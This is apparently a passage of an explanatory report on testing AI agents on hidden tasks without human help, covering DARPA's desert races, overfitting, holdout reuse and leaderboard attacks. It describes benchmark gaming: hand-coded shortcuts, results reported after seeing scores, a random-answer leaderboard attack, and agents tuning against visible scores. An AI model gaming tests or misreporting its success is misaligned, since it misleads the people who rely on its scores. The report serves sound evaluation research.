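# Testing autonomous agents on hidden conditions and without human help

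## What is a hidden, unsupervised test?

A hidden, unsupervised test measures what an autonomous system can do under three rules: the people who built the system do not see the test conditions beforehand, nobody helps the system during the attempt, and the standard of success, along with any prize, is written down before the attempt begins. All three rules applied in the desert race for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in October 2005. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that teams learned the exact route two hours before their start, the vehicles had to drive with full autonomy, and the fastest to finish 132 miles in under ten hours would win $2 million. Researchers now apply the same rules, more or less strictly, to computer programs that write software, analyse data and operate websites.

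"Unsupervised" here means without human help. This is different from unsupervised learning, which means training a model on unlabelled data.

### The system and the people around it

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, note that the traditional definition covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. The word has narrowed since the arrival of language models (programs trained on large amounts of text), and many researchers now treat it as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model decides what happens next. For software, *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a usable working definition. A model is a learned function that turns a context, such as text or images, into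 an output. An agent calls a model one or more times while interacting with the outside world. It receives a task, keeps track of its progress, observes what its actions did, and continues or stops.

The software wrapped around the model, called the harness, gives it prompts, tools and memory, and carries out its actions. The word is older than AI agents and still has several uses. In software testing, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recounts, a test harness is the scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under observation, and an evaluation harness gives a model tasks and grades the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition even of the agent's own harness. The word "harness" alone is best kept for the agent's harness, because its quality affects the agent's score. OpenAI reported that two settings in the interface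 to its model GPT-5.6, which retain the model's reasoning and condense long histories, raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. An evaluation of "an agent" is therefore an evaluation of the model and harness working together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, lists harness design among the extra difficulties of testing agents, along with the agents' reliability and the set-up of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which they run.

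The developer is whoever builds, trains or configures the system under test. The evaluator sets the test, runs it and scores it. One company is often both. A run is a single attempt at a task from start to finish. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, evaluators usually make several. The scoring rule is the formula that turns what happened in a run into a score, and the scorer is the program or person that applies it. A careful scorer checks the result instead of relying on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

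An invented example illustrates the three rules. A company builds a delivery robot and wants to show that it can deliver parcels to doors in any town. In each run, the robot must deliver ten parcels to ten doors along one street, in order. It earns a point for every parcel that reaches the right door within 60 minutes, and it needs eight points to pass. On a street that neither the robot nor the company has seen, with nobody helping, the robot finds two doors and spends the rest of the hour looking for the third. It earns two points, but the company will report nine.

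### Conditions withheld

A held-out condition is a course, task or environment that the evaluator uses for scoring and the developer has not seen before the test. Holding it out keeps people from mistaking preparation for ability when an agent scores well.

The company runs its robot on the street where it has practised for months. Its engineers have stored the position of every kerb and door, so the robot hardly needs to recognise anything, and it delivers the first four parcels in twelve minutes. Then it reaches a trailer that somebody parked across the pavement that morning and stops for good. It scores four instead of two because the engineers had mapped the street.

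Many benchmarks for agents (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) hold only a few hundred tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many of them. Keeping the test tasks secret is not enough if they resemble the known ones too closely. Kapoor and colleagues' principle is that the more general the agent's intended use, the more the held-out material should differ from what the developer has seen. If the company claimed only that its robot could serve this one street, practice there would be fair and the four points would be valid, at least until the street changed. But the company claims that the robot can serve any town, so the evaluator has to test it on other streets.

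*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data from particle-physics experiments, shows how an evaluator can build in such differences. The evaluators simulate many datasets, each with a different true value that only they know, and the agent has to produce an analysis that recovers the value from the data. Because the value changes between datasets, it would not help to recite a published figure or use a method that happened to fit one dataset.

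### Help forbidden

An unsupervised run is one without human intervention. An intervention is anything a person does during the run that changes what the system does or can do, such as steering, advising or repairing it. When people intervene, their skill gets credited to the system.

An engineer picks up a remote control, steers the robot around the trailer in twenty seconds and lets it continue on its own. The robot delivers three more parcels within the hour, raising its score from four to seven. It could not have delivered those three without the engineer, because everything beyond the trailer was out of reach. In any long task whose steps build on each other, a small early intervention also makes the later points possible, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much of the score depended on them.

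A real parallel is Princeton's vehicle, which covered 10 of the 132 miles in the 2005 race. Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2005 Grand Challenge* reports that the vehicle later drove most of the course autonomously, including the winding descent of a mountain pass at night, and that mud and ruts which had formed since the race were "manually avoided". The team thought these drives confirmed that the vehicle was robust and reliable. The drives may well reflect real improvement, but the team knew the course by then, and a person judged how to avoid the mud and ruts.

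Information can also be a form of help. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which simple feedback raised the language model GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. For that reason, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) withholds even the verdict on the agent's work. A coding agent works through 20 requests on the same body of code, each in a fresh conversation. After every submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for the new request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the results. An agent left to work alone by its user gets no verdict either, and one thing the evaluators want to know is whether it can tell that its own work is correct. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) allows some feedback. It tests an agent that has to build another agent, and during a development phase the building agent may submit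 drafts and see which problems they solved. Feedback ends when the development budget runs out, and a program then scores the last version on tasks that the building agent has not seen.

A system's own learning during a run does not count as human intervention. Under the rules of an AI challenge run by NIST, the US standards institute, a system may adapt while it processes the test data, as long as it does not carry what it learned into later runs. Participants may not examine the data.

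An unsupervised score may understate how useful an agent is to someone who supervises its work. Kapoor and colleagues describe supervision as a spectrum, from an analyst who checks every line a chatbot produces to one who hands over a dataset and a question and waits for the answer. Most real use lies somewhere in between, with people correcting and confirming as they go.

### Reward fixed beforehand

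The company now has seven points and needs eight. Two more parcels arrived late, after 66 and 71 minutes. After looking at the log, the managers decide that 75 minutes is a fair limit for a street with an obstruction, and they announce nine out of ten. Although the robot did nothing differently, the managers turned a fail into a pass by changing the limit after seeing the result. That would be true even if 75 minutes were the more sensible limit, because they chose it knowing which parcels it would add.

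Someone who hears only "nine out of ten" cannot work out the figure of two from it. The effects of the faults also depend on each other. If the engineer had stayed away, the longer time limit would not have helped, because the robot would have stood behind the trailer for the extra fifteen minutes too.

A test's standards may change, provided they change before the test begins. An early version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* required a winning time of less than six hours for the first desert race, in March 2004. DARPA raised the limit to ten hours in April 2003, after comments from potential entrants. The race was still nearly a year away, so DARPA could not have known whom the change would favour.

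Much of an evaluator's leeway comes from choosing how to combine several runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three runs, the first formula gives about 98% and the second about 42%. Both measures are legitimate. As Anthropic explains, one success is enough for a tool whose user can pick the answer that works, while customers who rely on an agent need it to succeed every time. But a developer who chooses the formula after seeing the results can describe the same agent as almost perfect or as unreliable.

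Developers can report inaccurate results without acting in bad faith. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of two agents had left out benchmark tasks when reporting results, one task in one case and eight in the other. Both had also marked some incorrectly completed tasks as correct. Kapoor and colleagues treat these errors as bugs and attribute them to the lack of a common evaluation procedure.

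A rule written in advance can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a benchmark of simulated customer service because it used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen. The evaluator can fix such a rule for the next round, but changing it for a completed run would again mean setting the standard to fit the result.

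### Learned or hand-written, software or embodied

The delivery robot has a body, unlike the coding agents. This difference is separate from whether a system learned its behaviour from data or follows instructions that a programmer wrote. People often confuse the two distinctions, assuming that robots are programmed by hand and that software agents get all their behaviour from training.

STeP is a counterexample among software agents. In mid-2024 it led the leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. It completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP uses a language model, but Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written policies by hand for particular benchmark tasks. For instance, to reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent adds a fixed ending with the user's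 name to the web address, which works until the site changes its addresses. Embodied systems (vehicles and robots that sense and move in the physical world) can just as well combine hand-written rules with trained components. A desert vehicle may follow hand-written rules for steering and braking while a trained component distinguishes track from brush.

*HODAgent* (2026) uses one agent design in both settings, a simulation and a humanoid robot. In the simulation, a checking program examines sealed records after each run. For the physical robot, evaluators need synchronised audio, video, robot state and controller outcomes. Because the agent design is the same, the difference in evidence comes from the body. A physical robot is also subject to weather and wear, and someone must be able to stop it before it hurts anybody. Learning instead affects how knowledge of the test gets into the system.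 A trained model can pick up a shortcut from its training data without anybody intending it, whereas in hand-written software a programmer has to write the shortcut in.

### Why the question matters in 2026

People now leave agents to work alone for long stretches. Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising agency Monks, described coding agents working for 36 to 48 hours "and not making mistakes", according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. His claim is about his own company's agents, which did much of the checking themselves. Anthropic measured much shorter uninterrupted runs for its coding agent, Claude Code. The longest one in a thousand grew in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds, The Decoder reported. These figures run only to early 2026.

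An agent that runs unattended lacks the usual safeguard of human review. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, observes that nobody is there to review each action before it happens. *Atlas* (2026), for example, describes a research agent with an overnight mode in which every tool runs without approval and the agent may not stop to wait for an answer. People then have to rely more on what they knew about the agent before they left it alone.

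Figures from everyday work are a poor substitute for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks its researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). Gear Live (2026) reports that the company had disclosed in September that a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under the rule against help, none of the tasks where a person stepped in would count as an unsupervised success.

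Public benchmarks use fixed tasks, but developers know what those tasks are. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair reported faults in popular open-source programs, rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year. Either growing ability or growing familiarity with the tasks could produce such a rise. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined in 2024, seven had no held-out tasks and no announced plan to add any. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, measures the difference between performance on visible and hidden cases by scoring each finished piece of work on both with the same formula. In July 2026, NIST (2026) opened a programme that tests AI models on unreleased data, to keep that data out of their training. The programme began with three tests and results for one model.

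## Why does a test lose its value once developers know it?

A test is a sample of the conditions in which a system will work. Developers who know the sample can raise the system's score without improving its performance in other conditions. They can build their knowledge of the sample into the system, or they can try many versions and keep whichever happens to score best. Neither method requires dishonesty, and the second works even if developers see only their scores and not the tasks.

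### Fitting and overfitting

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) gives a clear account of the problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The paper treats an evaluation as an interaction between an evaluator and a designer, whom this report calls the developer. The test is based on a target distribution, which is the range of conditions in which the agent ought to work and how likely each one is. In the paper's model, the developer is self-interested and wants the agent with the highest score, even if that agent does badly elsewhere. Whiteson and colleagues think that real researchers' bias is mostly unintentional, and that a test even a selfish developer cannot exploit also saves honest developers from worrying about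 their own bias.

Evaluation overfitting occurs when an agent does well in the test but not in the target distribution. Customising an agent to the target itself is "fitting", which Whiteson and colleagues consider always desirable. The delivery robot's stored map of its practice street is fitting if the company promises to serve only that street, but overfitting if it promises to serve any town. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether an agent is overfitted without first specifying the target.

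Overfitting can happen at several levels. In data overfitting, what the agent has learned is too closely tied to one sample of data, so it fails on new data from the same environment. For example, a robot may memorise its training photographs of the doors on a street, then miss the same doors in the rain. In environment overfitting, the developer has customised the learning method itself to one environment, and the method performs poorly in others it was meant for. The stored map is an example. Uncertainty overfitting arises when the evaluator announces a range of test conditions that only approximates the intended range. Suppose the evaluator says that all test streets will be suburban, and the company builds a robot that handles every suburb but no blocks of flats. The robot will pass, although many of its customers live in flats.

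### A winner that cannot learn

Mountain Car is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a simulated car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to roll back and forth to gather speed. The agent driving it loses a point for every time step. Researchers have long known the optimal policy, the rule that gives the best action in every situation. Suppose a developer submits an agent that starts with this policy and never changes it. An agent that learns has to spend its early attempts exploring, which loses points, so the agent that cannot learn beats every agent that does. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) notes that the agent with the fixed policy would fail catastrophically on almost any other task.

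This entry would fool nobody, but a developer who has worked on Mountain Car for months also puts knowledge into the agent by choosing its learning rate or initial estimates, which is much harder to see. Whiteson and colleagues accept that results from a single known environment can be meaningful if developers make an honest effort to ignore what they know. They object that nobody can be sure whether a better score reflects a better algorithm or more knowledge of the problem.

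They thought reinforcement learning was especially prone to environment overfitting because developers usually have the simulator, which can produce as much data as they want. In much of the rest of machine learning, data is scarce, so developers are unsure what new data will look like and have to prepare for a range of possibilities. A simulator also makes data overfitting easy to avoid, since the evaluator can generate new data for each test. The usual safeguards of machine learning do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. More than a decade later, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, still describe ideas such as the split between training and test data as "either different or non-existent" in the field.

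A public benchmark for software agents is like the simulator in this way, because a developer can download it and run it as often as the budget allows. STeP includes hand-written web addresses for the sites in WebArena, which makes it a milder example of what the Mountain Car entry did.

### Drawing the test conditions at random

Whiteson and colleagues propose testing agents on many environments drawn at random, so that the developer cannot know in advance which one comes next. They write G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over that set. For each trial, the evaluator draws one environment, θ, from Θ according to μ. In a task from the reinforcement learning competitions, for example, an agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in one place while adapting in flight to wind that differed from trial to trial.

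In the **open** method, G is public. The developer can draw any number of practice environments from it, try any number of agents on them, and submit one. The evaluator then tests that agent on new draws. This protects against environment overfitting, because an agent tailored to one particular wind will lose points, and against data overfitting, because each trial generates new data. It does not protect against uncertainty overfitting. If G contains only steady winds but the real helicopter will fly on a gusty coast, the developer can still build an agent that excels only in steady wind.

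The **secret** method hides G from the developer, who receives a fixed set of practice environments. The evaluator then tests the agent on other environments from the same source. To do well, the agent has to cope with any range of conditions that could plausibly have produced the practice set, which adds protection against uncertainty overfitting. The evaluator does not have to write down Θ and μ, as long as they can produce sample environments for practice and testing. This helps when nobody knows the target exactly, as with the winds a helicopter will meet.

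Developers can't run a secret test themselves, so a neutral third party has to run it and guard the hidden information. Whiteson and colleagues thought this feasible in one-shot competitions, where all the agents take the test at about the same time and one group can keep the secret until the event is over. Comparing agents built three years apart would require guarding the same secret for three years, which they considered probably infeasible, so they preferred the open method for measuring progress over time. Evaluators who now maintain private task sets for software agents have to keep them secret over these longer periods.

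The **meta-generalized** method tries to protect against uncertainty overfitting without relying on secrecy. The evaluator is unsure which G is right, so they publish a distribution over candidates, H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of generalized environments and τ gives their probabilities. The test consists of several meta-trials. At the start of each, the evaluator draws one candidate, G*ᵢ*, and the agent then faces a series of environments drawn from it. One meta-trial might be twenty flights on a gusty coast, and the next twenty flights in a sheltered valley. After a few flights on the coast, the agent can expect more gusts, so pooling all the environments into one distribution would change the problem. A developer may still fit the agent to H, which can be wrong just as G can, so the test still depends on the evaluator's assumptions. The method also needs many trials, and Whiteson and colleagues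 expected the number to be prohibitive in many settings.

Whiteson and colleagues tried out the basic idea on tile coding, a way for an agent to store what it learns about continuous quantities such as position and speed. Tile coding lays grids over the possible values and keeps an estimate for each cell. A simple version needs to know the range of values in advance. If the assumed range is far too wide, most real values fall into a few cells and the agent cannot tell them apart. The researchers' adaptive version stretches its grids whenever a value falls outside them. This would bring no benefit in a single known environment, because the developer could find the range by experiment.

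They therefore generated many variants of Mountain Car and two other standard problems, Acrobot and Puddle World. The variants differed in random noise and starting conditions, and each distorted the agent's observations in its own way. Three families of agents competed: the adaptive one, one with a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. For each family, the experimenters tried 3,024 configurations on 25 practice environments, kept the one with the best average, and ran it once in each of 100 new environments. The adaptive agent beat the fixed-range agent on all three problems by statistically significant margins and roughly matched the cheater. Whiteson and colleagues concede that the set-up is artificial and designed to favour adaptation. The experiment shows that varied environments can reveal an ability that a single known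 environment would not, though it was not meant to establish that the winner would do well on a real machine.

Testing in many environments also complicates the scoring rule. Mountain Car deducts one point per step, but deducting 1,000 points per step would leave the problem unchanged and make it dominate any average across problems. Evaluators can instead count how often one agent beats another in the same environment. When Whiteson and colleagues pooled their three problems, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse on this head-to-head measure than the agent selected using it. Developers will tune for whichever measure they expect, so the evaluator has to choose it with the target in mind.

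### Keeping the best of many attempts

Choosing among 3,024 configurations raises a further problem, which exists even if the developer knows nothing about the tasks. Imagine 200 variants of an agent, each of which truly solves 50% of all tasks of the relevant kind. The developer tries all of them on the same 100 tasks, and we assume that they succeed and fail independently of each other. The standard error of each score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

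√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Most variants will score between 45% and 55%, but the best of the 200 should score about 50 + 2.75 × 5 ≈ 64%, because the highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.75 standard errors above the mean. On fresh tasks, that variant falls back to about 50%, because it was never better than the others.

The number of tasks affects the best score more than the number of variants tried does. The best of ten variants would score about 58%, and the best of 1,000 about 66%. But with 10,000 tasks, the standard error is only half a point, and the best of 200 variants would score about 51%.

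Real variants are rarely independent. Most are small modifications of one another and fail on many of the same tasks, so choosing the best score gains less from luck. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the best of 200 scores about 57% instead of 64%. With ρ = 1, the variants are effectively copies and choosing among them gains nothing, although all 200 can still be lucky on the same 100 tasks. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the 50 best entries in a competition to predict the quality of photographs and found their scores highly correlated, apparently because related programs failed on roughly the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives such similarity as a reason why reusing a test does less harm.

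Selection also picks up real differences between variants. Suppose that the true success rates of the 200 independent variants vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring variant would then score about 69%, but its true success rate would be about 60%. The developer is right to choose it but should not report 69% as its success rate. An unbiased estimate requires testing the chosen variant on tasks that played no part in the choice. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the very end.

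A vault with few tasks also gives imprecise scores. If an agent that solves half of all tasks of this kind is tested on 55 hidden ones, each marked pass or fail, the standard error is √(0.25 / 55), or about 6.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, about 13 points either way, so the agent could easily score anything from 37% to 63% even without any selection. Halving the interval would take four times as many tasks, and narrowing it to 3 points either way would take more than 1,000. Running the agent several times on each task averages out its randomness but adds no new tasks, so it cannot show whether these 55 happened to suit the agent.

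Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than comparing each with a fixed standard if they tend to fail on the same tasks, because the shared difficulty cancels out. Chance still has a large effect on the result when there are few tasks. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically hold at least 10,000 examples, which gives a confidence interval of about one percentage point.

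### Limiting what each score reveals

Developers want feedback, but each score an evaluator reports reveals a little about the hidden test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly this adds up. The experiment used 20,000 examples, each described by 10,000 random numbers and labelled at random, so no program could predict new labels correctly more than half the time. Half of the examples were used for training and the other half were held out to check the results. A simulated analyst found numbers that correlated with the label in both halves, then predicted labels by a majority vote of the 500 strongest. The predictions were right for over 63% of the held-out examples, but for only about 50% of fresh ones.

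With a holdout as large as 10,000 examples, choosing the best of 200 finished programs would have inflated the score by less than 1.5 points. The analyst inflated it much more by checking each of the 10,000 numbers against the holdout and then combining hundreds of small coincidences. A large hidden set therefore protects much less when developers can use earlier results to decide what to try next.

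Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which an algorithm called Thresholdout controls. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a program's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two values differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value, also with noise added, and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once it reaches the limit, it stops answering.

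The method uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's data. Here the answers hardly depend on any one example in the holdout, so the analyst cannot exploit its peculiarities. An analyst who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions before the budget runs out. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting, and its estimates were at most about 4 points off. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 numbers that did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so the results are encouraging but the formal guarantee does not cover them.

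Blum and Hardt designed a simpler scheme for competitions. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gives participants the test examples without the correct answers. They submit answers as often as the rules allow and see their scores on a public leaderboard, which uses only part of the test examples. The rest determine the final ranking. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on the leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject. A participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The sets that remain are slightly more accurate than chance on the leaderboard examples, and the vote adds up their small advantages. In a simulation, such an entry scored far above chance on the 4,000 leaderboard examples but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

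The Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 62%, submissions that score 55% and 62.4% are both reported as 62%. A submission that scores 63.6% is reported as 64%, because the mechanism also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. An attacker who submits random answers can no longer tell which were slightly lucky, because nearly all of them get the same reply.

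On an ordinary leaderboard with *n* test examples, an attacker who makes *k* submissions can create an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions double the error. The Ladder keeps the error within a bound proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000 examples, going from 100 to 400 submissions raises that bound by only about 3%. The mechanism can withhold so much feedback because the guarantee covers only the best score so far.

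Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real submissions to the photograph competition using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant, so honest participants would have lost little. But the competition had seen little overfitting, so it could not show how much the Ladder would help. Participants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

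Neither scheme makes a very small test reliable. Even if a developer fixed 200 variants before seeing any scores, the standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would require about 1,800 tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 200 scores are within 5 percentage points of their true values.

### Less overfitting than people feared

Two studies in 2019 looked for damage from repeated use of the same tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had tested programs for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who labelled the images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet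 images. The best ImageNet program in the study dropped from about 83% to 72%.

The pattern across programs suggests that overfitting did not cause this drop. Later programs had been tuned for more years on the same images, so if that tuning had merely exploited the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the programs hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. The ranking held up much better than the scores, which dropped by more than ten points after an unintended change in difficulty.

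Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty. They studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with over 35,000, and compared scores on the public leaderboard with scores on test examples that participants had received no feedback on. Kaggle usually splits the examples between the two sets at random, so consistently higher scores on the leaderboard would point to overfitting. They found little overfitting, and even among the best entries the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

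The exceptions support the arithmetic above. Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One of the five had not split its data properly at random, and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One of these four had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse. They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable at all.

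Blum and Hardt had already offered one reason why reuse often does little harm. A participant who checks the leaderboard only to see whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best ignores the small differences that an attacker would exploit, much as the Ladder does. Most participants are trying to solve the problem, and the attack takes deliberate effort.

### Why agents are a harder case

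These findings concern only overfitting through scores. Kaggle's participants never saw the correct answers, and each final ranking used results that nobody had used for tuning, so the studies do not show that a test stays sound after its answers become public. Most agent benchmarks also have far fewer than 10,000 tasks, and several tasks based on the same website or codebase may provide little more information than one, as with recordings from the same person.

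The more recent *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is less reassuring than the Kaggle figures, though it does not study agents either. It looks at programs that search for the best settings of a learning algorithm. About 40% of the searches showed overtuning, meaning that they ended on settings that did at least slightly worse on new data than settings they had already found. Agents can now run such searches themselves whenever they can see a score.

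The biggest difference is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept the findings of 2019, which they call deeply surprising, but argue that they do not settle the matter for generative AI. Traditional machine learning tests a program on new examples of a familiar kind. People expect a language model to handle unfamiliar tasks, and a test of that ability is worthless if the tasks were in the model's training data. Every major language model they tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They discuss generative models in general, but an agent built around such a model has the same knowledge.

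Answers are also hard to keep hidden. In a Kaggle competition on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgot to reset the timestamps, so participants could read the answers off them. In another competition, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data.

Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. They all worked at Kaggle, which benefits if the field adopts competitions as its standard, but the rule does not depend on using Kaggle. A serious drawback is that other researchers can no longer repeat the same test to check a result. They accept this, and suggest that evaluators keep a repeatable procedure for making new tasks instead of a fixed set. This resembles the open method of Whiteson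 and colleagues, in which everyone may know how the evaluator draws the tasks as long as nobody knows which tasks will be drawn next.

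## How did DARPA hide the course from vehicle builders?

DARPA's first desert race, on 13 March 2004, ended up resembling a secret draw from a known set, because builders could look up the possible routes but only the agency knew which one it would choose. DARPA explained in the race rules that future combat vehicles would have to manage without road signs or pre-programmed routes. A team that knew the course could store a safe path in the vehicle's memory, much as the delivery robot's engineers mapped its practice street. Over the next two decades, DARPA tried several ways to prevent this, and each left builders knowing different things about the test.

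### One route out of seventeen

The 2004 course ran 142 miles across the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours would win $1 million. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the agency chose the Mojave because its terrain resembles the places where US forces operate in the Middle East. The time limit required an average of about 14 mph, close to the 15 to 20 mph that DARPA considered useful to the military.

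Teams received the route on a CD as a list of waypoints, each with a latitude and longitude, a speed limit and the width of the corridor in which the vehicle had to stay. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (2004), by Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues on Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, reports 2,586 waypoints, or about one every 290 feet. The file therefore described the course of the road in detail, but it did not include the fence posts, rocks and ruts, which the vehicle had to detect for itself.

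The rules promised teams the file two hours before the start, but they got it earlier. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* gives an eyewitness account of a Red Team member collecting the file on CD at 3:20 a.m., more than three hours before the first vehicle left at 6:30. The Red Team had 14 people use the time to adjust its vehicle's planned path and speeds.

The possible routes became public long before the race, because a race across public land needs permits. In June 2003, Hilderbrand (2003) reported in *Permits requested for robotic car race* that DARPA had applied for permission to use three possible routes. The local office of the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that manages the land, later put maps of the routes it was considering on its website. The *Public document archive* kept by Team Overbot, a competing team, lists copies dated 1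 January 2004. That month the press reported that the routes had leaked, and one builder complained that the race was now about preprogrammed vehicles. A DARPA spokesperson replied that the maps showed a thousand miles or more of possible routes, so the teams still did not know where their vehicles would go. Eight days before the race, the bureau described all 17 candidate routes in a notice closing the land to the public, published in the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official journal.

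DARPA's reply was reasonable for the course as a whole but not for its beginning. All 17 routes started in Stoddard Valley, and 11 of them crossed Daggett Ridge soon afterwards. If every route was equally likely, a team that surveyed the ridge had about a 65% chance that its vehicle would cross it. The race was decided on that ridge, where the two leading vehicles stopped. Of the 13 vehicles that took part, the Red Team's Sandstorm went farthest, stopping on the mountain switchbacks after 7.4 miles. The runner-up got stuck at mile 6.7, two-thirds of the way up the ridge.

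DARPA's rules banned teams from driving or surveying the route only during the last two hours before the start, so teams could survey possible routes earlier. Urmson and colleagues report that the Red Team drove many of the possible routes and recorded their positions to within a metre. The team also collected about 650 gigabytes of maps, aerial images and elevation data for a region of some 50,000 square miles. Its planning program gave so much weight to the recorded drives that it chose an off-road track the team had driven rather than a highway the team had not.

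Secrecy still limited the team's preparation, because the many possible routes made it impractical to prepare thoroughly for all of them. Team members spent about 1,000 hours correcting road maps of the region, but the corrections covered too little of it and were not reliable enough. They gave up on a perfect map and built software for quickly correcting maps of the narrow strip that DARPA would reveal on race day.

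It is unclear how much the preparation helped. Team Overbot (2005) thought that planning by hand had helped little, since Sandstorm crashed three times in eight miles. It also considered stored road data nearly worthless because DARPA's waypoints followed the roads so closely. It claimed that the builders of the third-placed vehicle had privately admitted to doing little more than following the line between the waypoints as precisely as possible. This is a rival's second-hand account, and the vehicle with the most elaborate preparation did go farthest. But each vehicle had only one run, so it is impossible to tell how much of the Red Team's result was due to its maps, its sensors or luck. If Team Overbot was right, the leak helped teams less than the file DARPA gave them all.

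### A closed desert

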